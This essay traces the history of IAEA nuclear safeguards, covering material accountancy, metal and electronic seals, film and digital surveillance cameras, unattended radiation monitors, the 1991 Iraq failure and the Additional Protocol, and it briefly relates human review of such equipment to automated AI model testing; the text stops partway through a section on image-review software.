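# Unattended monitoring equipment and human judgment in IAEA safeguards, and what carries over to automated AI model testing

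## What IAEA safeguards check, and who does the work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna. Governments set it up in 1957 to spread the civilian use of nuclear technology and to check that the technology does not end up in weapons programs. It does this checking through safeguards, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2021) describes as technical measures by which the IAEA independently and objectively verifies that a State can account for its nuclear material and has not diverted it to nuclear explosives. Inspectors do some of this work on site. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors monitor when no inspector is there, and IAEA staff later interpret the records.

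### What a State agrees to

Most States accept safeguards through a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires one from every party except the five nuclear-weapon States it recognizes: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agreements follow a single model, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA issued in 1972.

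Paragraph 2 of the IAEA's model agreement gives the Agency the right and the duty to see that safeguards apply to all source or special fissionable material (in practice uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all peaceful nuclear activities on a State's territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere else. This scope makes the agreement comprehensive. The Agency applies safeguards only to verify that this material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, so reactor safety, for instance, is not part of an inspector's job.

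Every State with such an agreement must maintain its own system for accounting for and controlling nuclear material. According to the IAEA, this is because the committee that worked out the model in 1970 wanted a national organization in each country to lay the foundations for the international checks. The State gives the IAEA an opening inventory, reports later changes, supplies design information on its facilities and admits inspectors. During 2014, the IAEA received almost 1,000,000 accountancy entries in State reports (IAEA, 2015). Each entry is a claim by the party under inspection, so safeguards work consists of checking these claims against independent evidence.

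An additional protocol to a safeguards agreement gives the IAEA more information and wider access, including what it calls complementary access, which lets it enter a location within 24 hours, and in some cases at two hours' notice, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. A small quantities protocol suspends much of the agreement for a State with little or no nuclear material.

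### Diversion and the significant quantity

Diversion means taking declared nuclear material out of peaceful use. Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 sets the technical objective of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities, whether to weapons, to other explosive devices or "for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, the IAEA does not have to show that anyone is building a bomb or identify who took the material. If a large enough amount is missing and nobody can explain where it went, the technical case for diversion is already serious.

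The IAEA defines "large enough" by the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing 20 percent or more of that isotope. The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, so the total weight is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 125 kilograms at 20 percent. Both thresholds allow for material lost in processing, so neither is the amount of metal in a weapon.

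Detection also has to come in time to be useful. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave its timeliness goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as one month. The goal is longer for material that needs more processing before it could be used in a weapon. A yearly audit would be too infrequent to meet the one-month goal, which is one clear reason the IAEA leaves equipment in place between visits.

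### Three kinds of evidence

Material accountancy compares a State's declared quantities with the IAEA's own measurements. The operator divides a facility into areas and closes the books on each of them at intervals, much as a shop takes stock. The basic sum is

MUF = (B + R − S) − E

where B is the opening inventory, R the receipts, S the shipments and other removals, and E the closing inventory that the operator finds by physical count and measurement. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". If an area opens with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 60, the books predict 80. A physical inventory of 79.2 leaves 0.8 kilograms unaccounted for.

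That remainder can arise without theft, because powders stick to pipes and every scale has an error. The IAEA therefore has to ask whether the difference is larger than measurement error would produce. This is rarely a problem at a power reactor, where fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. It is the main difficulty at plants that handle liquids, powders or gases. If such a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the uncertainty on its yearly balance is 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Even honestly kept accounts could not rule out a diversion of that size. The IAEA prepares a statistical evaluation for every such plant with an inventory or throughput above one significant quantity, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). At the largest plants,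 the accounts need to be supplemented by other measures.

Containment and surveillance measures, such as seals, barriers and cameras, show whether anyone has moved or touched material or equipment, but they do not measure the material itself. An intact seal on a drum is evidence that the drum has stayed shut, but not that its contents matched the label when it was closed.

Inspectors do the rest in person. They audit records, count items, take gamma and neutron readings, and collect samples for laboratories. They also compare the building with the design information the State submitted, to see whether anyone has changed the plant in a way that would allow misuse. Unlike a camera pointed at a storage pond, an inspector can notice a new pipe or ask why a door is locked.

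Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 ranks this evidence, making material accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". Some proposals would have relied more heavily on seals and cameras, or on other alternatives to accountancy. Von Baeckmann and Powers, both IAEA staff members, responded to them in *IAEA Concerns About Advanced Containment and Surveillance Concepts*. They reported concern inside the Agency that such proposals often rested on unrealistic assumptions and could raise false expectations. The IAEA (2014) still kept accountancy, and the verification of accounts in the field, at the core when it explained its newer practice of planning safeguards for a State as a whole.

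Paragraph 6 of the model, by contrast, requires the Agency to take full account of technological developments in safeguards, to seek the best cost-effectiveness, and to use instruments at certain strategic points as far as present or future technology permits. Subparagraph (c) adds that verification should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle where material could readily be made into weapons, so a plutonium store gets far more attention than a warehouse of natural uranium. Together, the two paragraphs allow new equipment to be adopted continually but keep seals and cameras in a supporting role. Neither paragraph specifies who must interpret a record. The ranking applies to kinds of evidence, and the rule that people make the judgments comes from the provisions on inspections and on the Board of Governors, and from practice.

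### Continuity of knowledge: a cask of spent fuel

Equipment is useful mainly because it lets inspectors keep relying on an earlier measurement. A nuclear power plant keeps its spent fuel under water for some years and then, in many countries, moves it into heavy shielded casks for dry storage. While the fuel is still in the pond, an inspector can verify it, for example by using a device to view the faint blue light it gives off in water. The operator then loads the cask, under a camera or with an inspector present, and closes the lid, and the inspector attaches a seal.

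After that, the fuel is hard to check again, because the walls that protect workers from radiation also block most measurements, and reopening a cask is slow and expensive. On later visits the inspector checks that the cask is there and that its original seal is intact. If so, the IAEA can still rely on the measurement from the day of loading, perhaps decades later. It calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

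A broken seal does not prove that fuel is missing, since a careless forklift driver could have broken it, but the IAEA can no longer rely on its earlier measurement. It has to verify the contents again or find other evidence that they have not changed. If the inspector made a mistake when measuring the fuel at the pond, it can go unnoticed for as long as the seal stays intact.

The war in Ukraine has shown how important this arrangement can be. Spent fuel from the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine plants goes to a central dry store on the Chornobyl site, where the IAEA reports that safeguards rely on unattended monitoring with remote data transmission. Detectors and recorders run with no inspector present and send their data out of the facility. The Agency credits such systems with keeping continuity of knowledge at facilities that its inspectors had trouble reaching. North Korea, by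 contrast, expelled the inspectors in 2009, and according to Georgia Tech, outside knowledge of its weapons program now comes from satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data. Analysts can use those sources to tell that a reactor is running, but not to restore the lost record of what was in a particular store.

### Who does the work, and on what scale

Inspectors visit facilities, check their books and material, and review what the equipment recorded between visits. The Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors and a larger number of analysts and technicians, weighs all the evidence about each State and prepares a yearly conclusion on it. The Director General, Rafael Grossi since December 2019, heads the IAEA's staff, the Secretariat, and reports its findings to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member States, decides whether a State is in non-compliance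 with its agreement. It meets five times a year, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*.

The newest totals are for 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) took them from a video that the IAEA showed in Vienna that November: nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA's fact sheet for 2023 lists 3,136 verifications, 26,000 seals and 1,768 satellite images. The comparison suggests somewhat less field activity and considerably more use of satellite images in 2025, though two years are too few to show a trend.

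The Safeguards Statement for 2025, the IAEA's published summary of its yearly conclusions, covers 190 States and more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Sada Elbalad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Xinhua counts 191 States, and Madden, writing in *Viewpoint* as an IAEA evaluator in 2026, counts 192. The IAEA drew conclusions for 179 of the 190. The other 11 still had an older form of small quantities protocol, which gives the Agency neither an initial report on the State's material nor the right to verify it on site.

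The IAEA's conclusions vary in strength. For 75 States, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 63, all with additional protocols, it drew that conclusion only for declared material, because its staff were still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

In October 2022 the IAEA put the Department of Safeguards at around 870 people, of whom only about 275 were inspectors regularly deployed in the field. Borchers's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number, possibly because he counts differently. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards has grown faster than the staff. In 2014 the Department had about 850 people and a little over 193,500 significant quantities under safeguards. By 2022, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, the material had grown by about 19 percent to 230,754 significant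 quantities, while the staff had grown by about 2 percent.

According to the same 2022 figures, the IAEA spent 14,066 days on verification in the field across 1,353 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over ten days each. Many get much less, because paragraph 6(c) directs inspectors toward the sensitive plants. For the rest of the year, the IAEA's only first-hand knowledge of events inside a building comes from equipment.

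The IAEA put the availability of its digital cameras, measuring instruments, unattended systems and electronic seals above 99.9 percent in the year to June 2025. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so the figure measures whether the devices worked, not whether anyone looked at the right images and understood them.

People who test AI models now have to settle a similar division of labor. Model evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do. AI systems called evaluation agents can set up and run these tests, and automated graders can score the transcripts, which are the full records of what the tested model wrote and did. Somebody has to decide at which steps a named person must still examine the evidence before a result counts. The IAEA has had to answer that question for nuclear material since it began leaving cameras and seals in other people's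 buildings, and its first answers, in the 1970s, relied on film cameras and metal seals.

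## 1970–1997: film cameras, metal seals and the failure in Iraq

In the 1970s, the IAEA's equipment did very little by itself. A seal showed whether anyone had opened a container, and a camera took pictures at set intervals. Inspectors had to travel to the plant, collect the film and seals, and work out what had happened since their last visit.

The IAEA had no cameras in its first decade. Richter reports in *Containment and Surveillance* that by early 1976 it was using about 60 optical systems, most of them film cameras adapted from commercial models. In its *Bulletin* in 1977, the IAEA said the devices were useful because they could run unattended for long periods, which reduced inspection effort, and because they left a permanent record that inspectors could evaluate. It also acknowledged that a camera could show that a fuel cask had left a building, but in most cases not how much fuel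 was inside.

### The metal seal

In 1966 the IAEA was using a metal seal from the US Internal Revenue Service. Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed soldering techniques that made it harder to tamper with, and this version became the IAEA's standard seal. Its two metal halves lock together over the ends of a wire.

Each seal is identified by random scratches and smears of solder inside its cap, which nobody can reproduce on purpose. Staff record an image of these marks before the seal goes into use. At the plant, the inspector runs the wire through the lid and body of a container so that the lid cannot open while the wire is intact. The inspector then ties the ends inside the seal and locks its two halves together. Forcing the halves apart leaves visible damage. On a later visit, the inspector replaces the seal and takes the old one to Vienna, where staff compare its marks with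 the earlier image.

The seals had to go to Vienna because they could be counterfeited. Someone could cut off a seal, remove material and attach a copy good enough to fool an inspector at the container. Only the magnified comparison would expose the copy, so the seal was reliable but slow to reveal tampering. If an inspector attached a seal in January and removed it in December, a copy fitted in February could go unnoticed for ten months, unless it was poor enough to fail a visual check in between. The IAEA (1985) described a compromise in which inspectors checked seals on the spot at intervals tied to how quickly the material could be turned into a weapon, and headquarters examined a sample of the metal ones.

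A seal does not stop anyone from getting in, and an intact one proves little if the container has a hole in the back, so the inspector also has to examine the walls and the wire. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) reported that staff still verified about 20,000 metal seals a year and described the visual comparison as very labor intensive. The seal lasted because it is cheap and an inspector can attach it in moments, which reduces exposure in places with radiation.

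By 1977 the IAEA was already looking for seals that could be checked faster. One candidate used a bundle of optical fibers whose pattern of light an inspector could check on site. Another was an electronic seal whose display changed over time in a sequence known only to the inspector. The plant operator could have read the display over the telephone, and the inspector would have known whether the seal had been opened without anyone having to travel. The operator could not have faked a reading without knowing the sequence.

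### Film cameras

The IAEA's most common camera was a Minolta Super-8, a home movie camera. A timer made it expose single frames at a preset interval, and its housing was designed to reveal tampering. By 1978 the main system was the Twin Minolta, which used two cameras so that one could keep recording if the other failed. According to Richter, about 200 had been deployed by the late 1980s.

The inspector chose a spot overlooking a sensitive area, such as the top of the reactor or the spent fuel pond, set the timer and left. *Quality Assurance Procedures for the IAEA Department of Safeguards Twin Minolta* (Rubinstein, Bussolini and colleagues, 1986) describes written procedures for positioning the cameras, installing them and reviewing the film. A mistake at any of these steps could spoil months of records.

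At the next visit, which was often short, the inspector checked the housing for tampering and replaced the film and batteries. The IAEA measured its work in person-days of inspection and warned that one person-day could mean eight hours in a plant or a very brief stop to change a film.

Inspectors sometimes developed the film in hotel bathtubs and sinks, with mixed results, until they got a portable dry process from Kodak. The IAEA considered the need for processing one of film's main drawbacks, because inspectors could not discuss the pictures with the facility operator during the visit. A puzzling frame might have had a simple explanation, but by the time anyone saw it, the people who could have explained it were in another country.

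To review a film, the inspector ran it slowly through a projector and stopped at frames that needed a closer look. Richter calls this a very laborious job, and on some machines a frame burned if the inspector stopped on it for too long. The inspector looked mostly for fuel casks and compared each appearance and disappearance with the operator's records. For example, if the film showed a cask arriving at the pond on March 3 and leaving on March 4, and the operator had recorded one shipment on March 4, the film and the records agreed. If the film showed another cask on March 20 and the operator had recorded nothing, the inspector had an anomaly, an observation that did not fit the declarations, and had to find the cause.

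The film did not show what was inside a cask, so inspectors needed a rule for estimating how much fuel it held. According to the IAEA's *Design Measures to Facilitate Implementation of Safeguards*, the agency traditionally assumed that a cask held no more than its declared capacity if the inspector could confidently recognize it as a type listed in the plant's design information. This assumption became less reliable once operators had fuel assemblies that they could take apart, because the loose rods might pack more tightly. After that, inspectors had to check the remaining fuel again whenever they saw a cask.

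The first attempt to have a machine help with the review came in about 1981, when Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built a scanner that projected the film and copied a frame to a video disc whenever the scene changed. It worked well where almost nothing happened, but in busy areas it copied so many frames that the disc often filled up and the review stopped. Better review software came only with video and digital cameras.

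### Choosing the picture interval

A camera that takes one picture an hour can miss a removal that takes 20 minutes. The IAEA therefore started from the shortest time in which someone could remove the material and set the interval between pictures well below it. It wanted at least two pictures of any movement, because a single picture shows that an object is there but not which way it is going. If a removal would take about 10 minutes, for example, the camera might take one picture a minute.

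Cameras in storage areas can leave longer intervals between pictures, because spent fuel has to travel in a large, heavy container that someone must bring in, load and lift out by crane. The IAEA still uses this reasoning to set its cameras' intervals, which range from one second to ten minutes or more.

The inspector also had to consider how many pictures would fit on a roll of film. Early Minolta models held 3,600 frames and later ones 7,200. If a roll of N frames must last D days, the interval between pictures cannot be shorter than D/N. If the shortest possible removal takes time T, the interval cannot be longer than T/2, or the camera might record the movement only once. Both conditions can hold only when T is at least 2D/N. The table gives the results for a camera that has to run for 90 days between visits, and it includes the television system with magnetic tape that the IAEA was testing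 in the 1970s.

| System | Pictures it could hold | Shortest interval over 90 days | Shortest movement certain to appear twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Minolta | 3,600 | 36 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Later Minolta | 7,200 | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Television with tape | 180,000 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |

A film camera and quarterly visits were therefore enough for a pond, where removing fuel is slow, but not for a place where a person could carry material out by hand. The IAEA had to send inspectors more often or use something other than film in such places.

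The method relied on the inspectors' estimate of how quickly material could be removed. If an operator found a faster route than they had imagined, and knew when the camera fired, even a complete film could miss the removal. Some Minolta timers could fire at random intervals, which made it harder to remove material between pictures. The Minolta also did not print the date on its frames, so inspectors had to work it out from the frame count. At an 18-minute interval, a cask in frame 2,000 had appeared 25 days after the start, provided the timer had run properly.

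Tape removed most of these limits and stamped every picture with the date and time. It also gave inspectors far more to look at. Even with film, if each of the 200 Twin Minolta systems exposed a full 7,200-frame roll every three months, there were nearly 5.8 million frames a year, counting only one camera of each pair.

### What happened when a record was inconclusive

Lights failed, batteries ran out early, and someone could park a crane in front of the lens. The resulting gaps in the film left inspectors unable to tell whether everything was in order. The IAEA treated such a gap, like a broken seal, as a loss of continuity of knowledge, and inspectors had to establish the inventory again by counting the items and, where necessary, measuring them.

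The IAEA was this strict because one of the diversion methods it considered for power reactors involved the operator taking irradiated fuel from the pond under cover of a "contrived surveillance failure". If inspectors accepted every dead battery as bad luck, an operator could easily hide a theft this way. The IAEA compared its position to airport security, which has to assume that any bag might contain a prohibited item without suspecting any particular passenger.

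Most gaps had innocent causes, so the rule meant a lot of work for little result. The IAEA's sample plan for a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, set aside four to six person-days a year for the three interim visits at which inspectors serviced the cameras. Establishing the inventory again took another two or three. One failed camera could therefore take up about half as much inspection effort as all three interim visits together, and fuel in sealed casks would take much more. The IAEA put two devices on the same area and divided large stores into separately sealed sections so that one failure would not force inspectors to check everything.

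Under this procedure, the inspector's only real decision was whether the record was good enough. If it was not, the next steps were largely fixed in advance.

### The Safeguards Criteria

Over time the IAEA fixed much more than that in advance. When Jon Jennekens became head of the Department of Safeguards in 1987, he wanted inspections to follow the same rules around the world. The project that followed, with Larrimore as technical secretary, took three years and produced the Safeguards Criteria, which came into force in 1991 (Larrimore, *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*).

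The Criteria set out the activities that the IAEA considered necessary for each type of facility. At light-water reactors, for example, inspectors check the seals on the reactor vessel at the annual inventory and every three months. At the inventory, they also check enough of the fresh fuel to have a 50 percent chance of detecting that all the nuclear material is missing from one assembly. The Department also used the Criteria afterwards to evaluate its own work, so managers judged inspectors against the same document the inspectors had followed.

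Under uniform rules, no government could claim that the IAEA had singled it out by giving its reactor more attention than the same reactor across the border. A standard list of activities also made the IAEA's performance easier to measure. The IAEA pointed out in 1985 that it could not judge its success by counting the diversions it had caught, because good safeguards discourage anyone from trying. It instead counted the share of facilities and material for which it had fully met its inspection goals.

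But the list covered individual facilities, so inspectors could complete every item at every plant in a country without anyone asking whether its nuclear program made sense as a whole. The Criteria included no questions such as whether a State with two research reactors needed the uranium it was importing, why it was buying high-strength steel, or why its nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement, did allow the IAEA to consider the character of a State's fuel cycle when planning inspections, and in 1983 the IAEA began studying a broader use of that clause. In practice, the number and type of plants determined the inspection effort, so States with large civilian nuclear industries got the most inspections. Larrimore recalls that they felt over-inspected.

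Critics have called the Criteria over-prescriptive and inflexible. Larrimore has defended them, saying they suited States that intended to keep their obligations, but he concedes that they were not enough where there was evidence that a State might be violating those obligations.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq made this hard to ignore. It had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its declared nuclear material was mainly at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad, and included highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and found the declared material in the locations recorded in the accounts.

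After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, which gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement. Within months inspectors had uncovered a large secret weapons program. Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium. The most advanced method used powerful magnets to separate uranium-235 from the heavier isotope, and Iraq was installing the equipment at Tarmiya, a site it had never declared. Some of the development work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near the safeguarded reactors, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

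The Safeguards Criteria took effect only that year, so they did not cause the failure in Iraq. They wrote down the established practices that had failed there.

More cameras would not have helped much. The IAEA puts cameras and seals on declared material in declared buildings, and Iraq had other uranium for its enrichment program, so it did not have to divert any from its declared stock. At Tuwaitha the records matched the material, the fuel was in place, and even perfect film of the reactor hall would have shown nothing unusual. In one small exception, Iraq separated a few grams of plutonium, some of it from uranium that it had secretly irradiated in a safeguarded reactor. Closer surveillance there might have raised questions, but the amount was less than a thousandth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as significant.

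The IAEA had described this blind spot in print six years earlier, in 1985. It wrote that the model agreement contained no specific procedure for verifying that a State's initial inventory report was complete, and called the omission "both noteworthy and easy to understand". It read its Statute as giving it no power to search for clandestine nuclear activity. It did check for flows of nuclear material between safeguarded plants and hidden ones, but this could reveal a hidden program only if the program took material from a declared plant or sent material to it. The IAEA also observed that member States might have their own information about unsafeguarded activities and could use it in judging how far to trust safeguards.

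The model agreement had always allowed special inspections when the IAEA considered the information from a State inadequate. The IAEA had not used this right in Iraq, and it would have been hard to justify doing so without information from outside the declared sites. When the Board of Governors reviewed the matter after the war, it reaffirmed the right, which suggests that the IAEA had been more cautious than its agreements required. The IAEA tested this right in North Korea in 1993. But inspectors could use it to look in a hidden building only if they had a reason to suspect that building, and the safeguards routine of the 1980s was not designed to give them one.

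### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2, so named because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years. Iraq was the main reason for the review, but *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone et al., 2019) also cites South Africa and North Korea as background to the reform. South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons before it accepted comprehensive safeguards, so the IAEA had to find out whether the country's first inventory was complete.

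In March 1995 the Board stated that safeguards should allow the IAEA to verify the "correctness and completeness" of States' declarations, so that there is credible assurance both that declared material has not been diverted and that there are no undeclared nuclear activities (reproduced in Stevens, 2011, *Drawing Safeguards Conclusions*). A declaration is correct if, for example, the 40 fuel assemblies it lists are in the pond and contain what the State says they contain. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that should be listed. Iraq's declaration had passed the test of correctness, but nobody had properly tested whether it was complete.

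These are very different tasks for an inspector. An inspector can check correctness with counts, measurements, seals and films, and a checklist works reasonably well for this. No finite list of checks can establish that a country has no secret plant. Someone has to weigh incomplete information of many kinds and judge whether it is consistent, and this became the job of the teams that evaluate each State.

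The IAEA could do some of the new work under its existing agreements. In 1995 the Board endorsed a first group of measures, including environmental sampling, remote monitoring and a wider use of information. Environmental sampling works because even a well-sealed nuclear process releases traces of material. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for particles of uranium or plutonium that do not match the declared work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA opened a clean laboratory for these samples at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, in December 1995. Unlike a camera, a wipe sample can reveal undeclared activity that took place before the inspector arrived.

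The other measures needed new legal authority, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. It requires a State to report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, on related research even if it involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can go at short notice to any building on a nuclear site, not just the agreed points in declared plants. They can also collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

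Under the protocol, the IAEA could have asked to see the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and it would have had a fair chance of finding something. Tarmiya would have been harder, since the IAEA would first have needed a reason to go there, perhaps from satellite images, export records or a tip from a government. Iraq would also have had to accept the protocol, which states are free to refuse.

The Protocol also dealt with how information gets from a plant to Vienna. Article 14 requires a State to permit and protect free communication between inspectors in the country and the IAEA's offices, including the unattended transmission of data from the IAEA's surveillance and measurement devices. The IAEA may use satellite links and other established systems for this, in consultation with the State. A reviewer in Vienna could then look at a camera's pictures while it was still running, whereas with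 film the IAEA had to wait for an inspector to collect the roll and for someone to develop it.

Remote monitoring had been on trial for years. In the 1980s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency developed a system called RECOVER, which used ordinary telephone lines to check whether safeguards devices in different parts of the world were still working. In 1992 a working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association proposed replacing some inspections with unattended equipment and evaluating the data at headquarters. Richter lists lower cost, less interference in plant operations and less radiation exposure for inspectors and plant staff among the reasons. After the Protocol, Nuclear Engineering International still described routine remote monitoring as in a preliminary phase, but it expected the IAEA's limited staff and the growing stockpile of nuclear material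 to speed up its adoption.

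## Since the late 1990s: digital cameras, unattended detectors and how inspectors review the data

The IAEA has used remote monitoring for routine safeguards since 1997. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment handbook, 6 systems were sending data to Vienna or a regional office in 1999, and 233 were in 2010. Over the same years, digital cameras replaced film and videotape. Software could check overnight whether a camera was working and pick out the pictures that might matter. Inspectors still had to examine those pictures and decide whether they were consistent with what the operator had declared, a task known as surveillance review.

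### Cameras

The IAEA built its first standard digital systems around the DCM-14, a compact module that turned the signal from an ordinary video camera into digital images. It also compressed, authenticated and encrypted the images, kept a copy on site and could detect changes in the scene. The systems ranged from a single portable unit to a set of 16 cameras feeding one recorder. Where a camera was hard to reach, a cable connected it to a recorder that an inspector could service somewhere safer.

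A two-gigabyte memory card in one of these units held up to 150,000 images, more than 20 times as many as the longest roll of film in a Minolta. That was enough for one picture every 52 seconds over a 90-day gap between visits. The inspector's time then replaced storage as the main limit on how often a camera could fire.

In 2012 the IAEA was due to start replacing these cameras with its Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), which takes color pictures as often as once a second. A sealed core protects the sensitive electronics, so outside technicians can replace other parts without casting doubt on the data. One NGSS camera can record four views at once, each with its own picture interval. As Sandia National Laboratories noted in a 2013 overview, this lets two inspectorates share a camera and keep separate data. The IAEA expected to finish the replacement in 2020, but in mid-2025 it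 described the transition as almost complete.

The IAEA had about 1,000 cameras in 2011. *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) put the number at over 1,400, and it has hardly changed since, with Xinhua reporting nearly 1,400 for 2025. The cameras still take separate pictures at intervals, as the film cameras did. Gabor Hadfi, who headed the IAEA's surveillance team in 2016, explained that this saves battery power and that single pictures are easier to process than continuous footage.

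### Radiation detectors

A camera can show a cask leaving a pond but not whether there is fuel inside. To check for fuel, the IAEA uses unattended monitoring systems, which combine radiation detectors and other sensors with a computer and backup power in a tamper-indicating cabinet. In 2016 it had about 160 of these systems, with 700 detectors and sensors in more than 40 countries.

Fresh fuel containing plutonium gives off neutrons but relatively little gamma radiation, while spent fuel gives off a great deal of gamma radiation. A row of detectors along the route between the reactor and the pond can therefore distinguish fresh fuel from spent fuel, and both from other irradiated material.

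These systems are particularly useful at CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that operators refuel several times a day while the reactor is running, so no inspector could be there every time. One set of detectors registers each fuel bundle as it leaves the core. Another counts the bundles on their way to the pond and records their direction, even when two travel together. A third monitors openings that the fuel has no reason to pass through, so any signal there needs an explanation.

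Some systems also compare their readings with the declared operation. At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from dissolved spent fuel, instruments in the tanks measure pressure and temperature, and software uses the readings to calculate volume and density. The software can recognize when a tank is being filled, sampled or emptied. It automatically determines whether the process is running as declared and alerts the inspector if it is not. At some uranium enrichment plants, a monitor sends a status message twice a day and raises an alarm if it cannot confirm that the uranium is low-enriched.

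This first comparison was easier to automate for tanks and pipes than for cameras. The software there only has to compare a few measurements with a known range, whereas a camera picture of a busy hall has no such range.

### Seals that inspectors can check on site

Inspectors had to send the old metal seal to Vienna for proper verification. The IAEA is gradually replacing it with the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, whose integrity inspectors can check on site. The agency also uses the COBRA seal, which contains a bundle of optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, and light shining through the rest makes a unique pattern. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and compares it with a new photograph on the next visit.

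Electronic seals also record when someone opened them. The Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS) sends a pulse of light around a fiber loop about eight times a second and logs the time and length of every opening. The IAEA said in 2011 that it knew of no way to splice the fiber, which is nine micrometers thick, between two pulses. If someone opens the housing, the seal erases its cryptographic keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures that the seal has enough power to do this.

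An electronic seal logs the exact time of a break, whereas a broken metal seal shows only that the break happened sometime since the last visit. With the exact time, an inspector can check whether the operator declared any work then. Plant staff can therefore attach electronic seals themselves, provided an IAEA inspector checks the seal before anyone detaches it. Niemeyer, Richter and colleagues (2013), in *Considering Integrated Safeguards and the State-Level Concept in the Development of Equipment*, say that remote transmission makes it easier to hand such tasks to the operator, such as sealing a cask in view of a camera. By mid-2025 the IAEA had begun replacing the EOSS with a newer model, which was in use at eight facilities in four States.

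### From the device to the inspector

Suppose a camera above a spent fuel pond photographs a cask hanging from the crane at 10:40 one morning. Before an inspector can rely on the picture, the IAEA has to know that it came from that camera, that it shows what was there at 10:40, and that nobody has changed it since.

The camera first signs the picture by computing a short code from the image and encrypting the code with a secret key stored in the camera's sealed core. The review software later checks this signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one pixel. The record also needs a reliable date and time, because otherwise someone could pass off an old picture of an undisturbed pond as a new one.

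Some older equipment, including the EOSS, used the same key to sign data and to check it. Anyone who could check a record could therefore also forge one, which is a problem when the IAEA shares equipment with a State or with Euratom, the European Union's inspectorate. NGSS cameras use one key for signing and another for checking, so the IAEA can give a partner the checking key without enabling it to forge pictures.

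A signature proves only that the camera recorded the image. If someone puts a photograph of the pond in front of the lens, the camera will sign its picture of the photograph. In 2011 the IAEA was developing a laser range finder to detect this, since the photograph would be much closer to the camera than the far side of the pond.

The camera can also encrypt its pictures, which states want because the images may reveal commercial secrets. The IAEA has its own reason to keep some data secret, even from the plant under inspection. For example, an IAEA instrument might read 0.5 percent too high at a plant that handles cans holding 10 kilograms of plutonium each. An operator who knew this could take 50 grams from every can, and the instrument would still show 10 kilograms. After 160 cans, the operator would have 8 kilograms, a significant quantity. The handbook therefore says that some readings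 may need protection until the IAEA has recalibrated the instrument.

The picture then goes into local storage. If the facility has no remote link, it stays there until an inspector collects it. At a 2002 workshop at Brookhaven National Laboratory, IAEA staff and equipment makers generally agreed that systems should be able to store 100 days of data, which leaves a 10-day margin if visits are 90 days apart. If there is a link, the picture goes to a data center in Vienna over an encrypted internet or satellite connection.

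The IAEA does not install such a link everywhere. In 2011 it required a cost-benefit analysis for every proposal and thought the expense might not be justified at light-water reactors in countries with an additional protocol. By mid-2025 it had approved routine remote transmission at light-water reactors in the United Arab Emirates, which has an additional protocol.

Each night the data center collects state-of-health data, such as battery level, temperature, failures and signs of tampering. Technicians normally review it every day, but they can take up to three working days. They can fix some faults from Vienna and send someone to the plant for others. Niemeyer and colleagues point out that these checks matter more when inspections happen at random and at short notice. If no inspector is due for months, the nightly check may be the only way to learn that a camera has stopped.

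State-of-health data must also be secure, because an intruder who learned that a backup battery was flat would know when to cut the power. The IAEA keeps this data separate from verification data, which consists of images, seal records and detector readings. Technical staff use state-of-health data to maintain the equipment, while inspectors use verification data to judge what happened at the plant. Under the handbook's rules, only verification data can support a conclusion about a facility.

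### Finding the pictures that matter

For more than 20 years inspectors reviewed the images with the General Advanced Review Station Software (GARS), which works much like an ordinary media player. It decrypts the images, checks their signatures, shows images from several cameras at once and flags changes in the scene.

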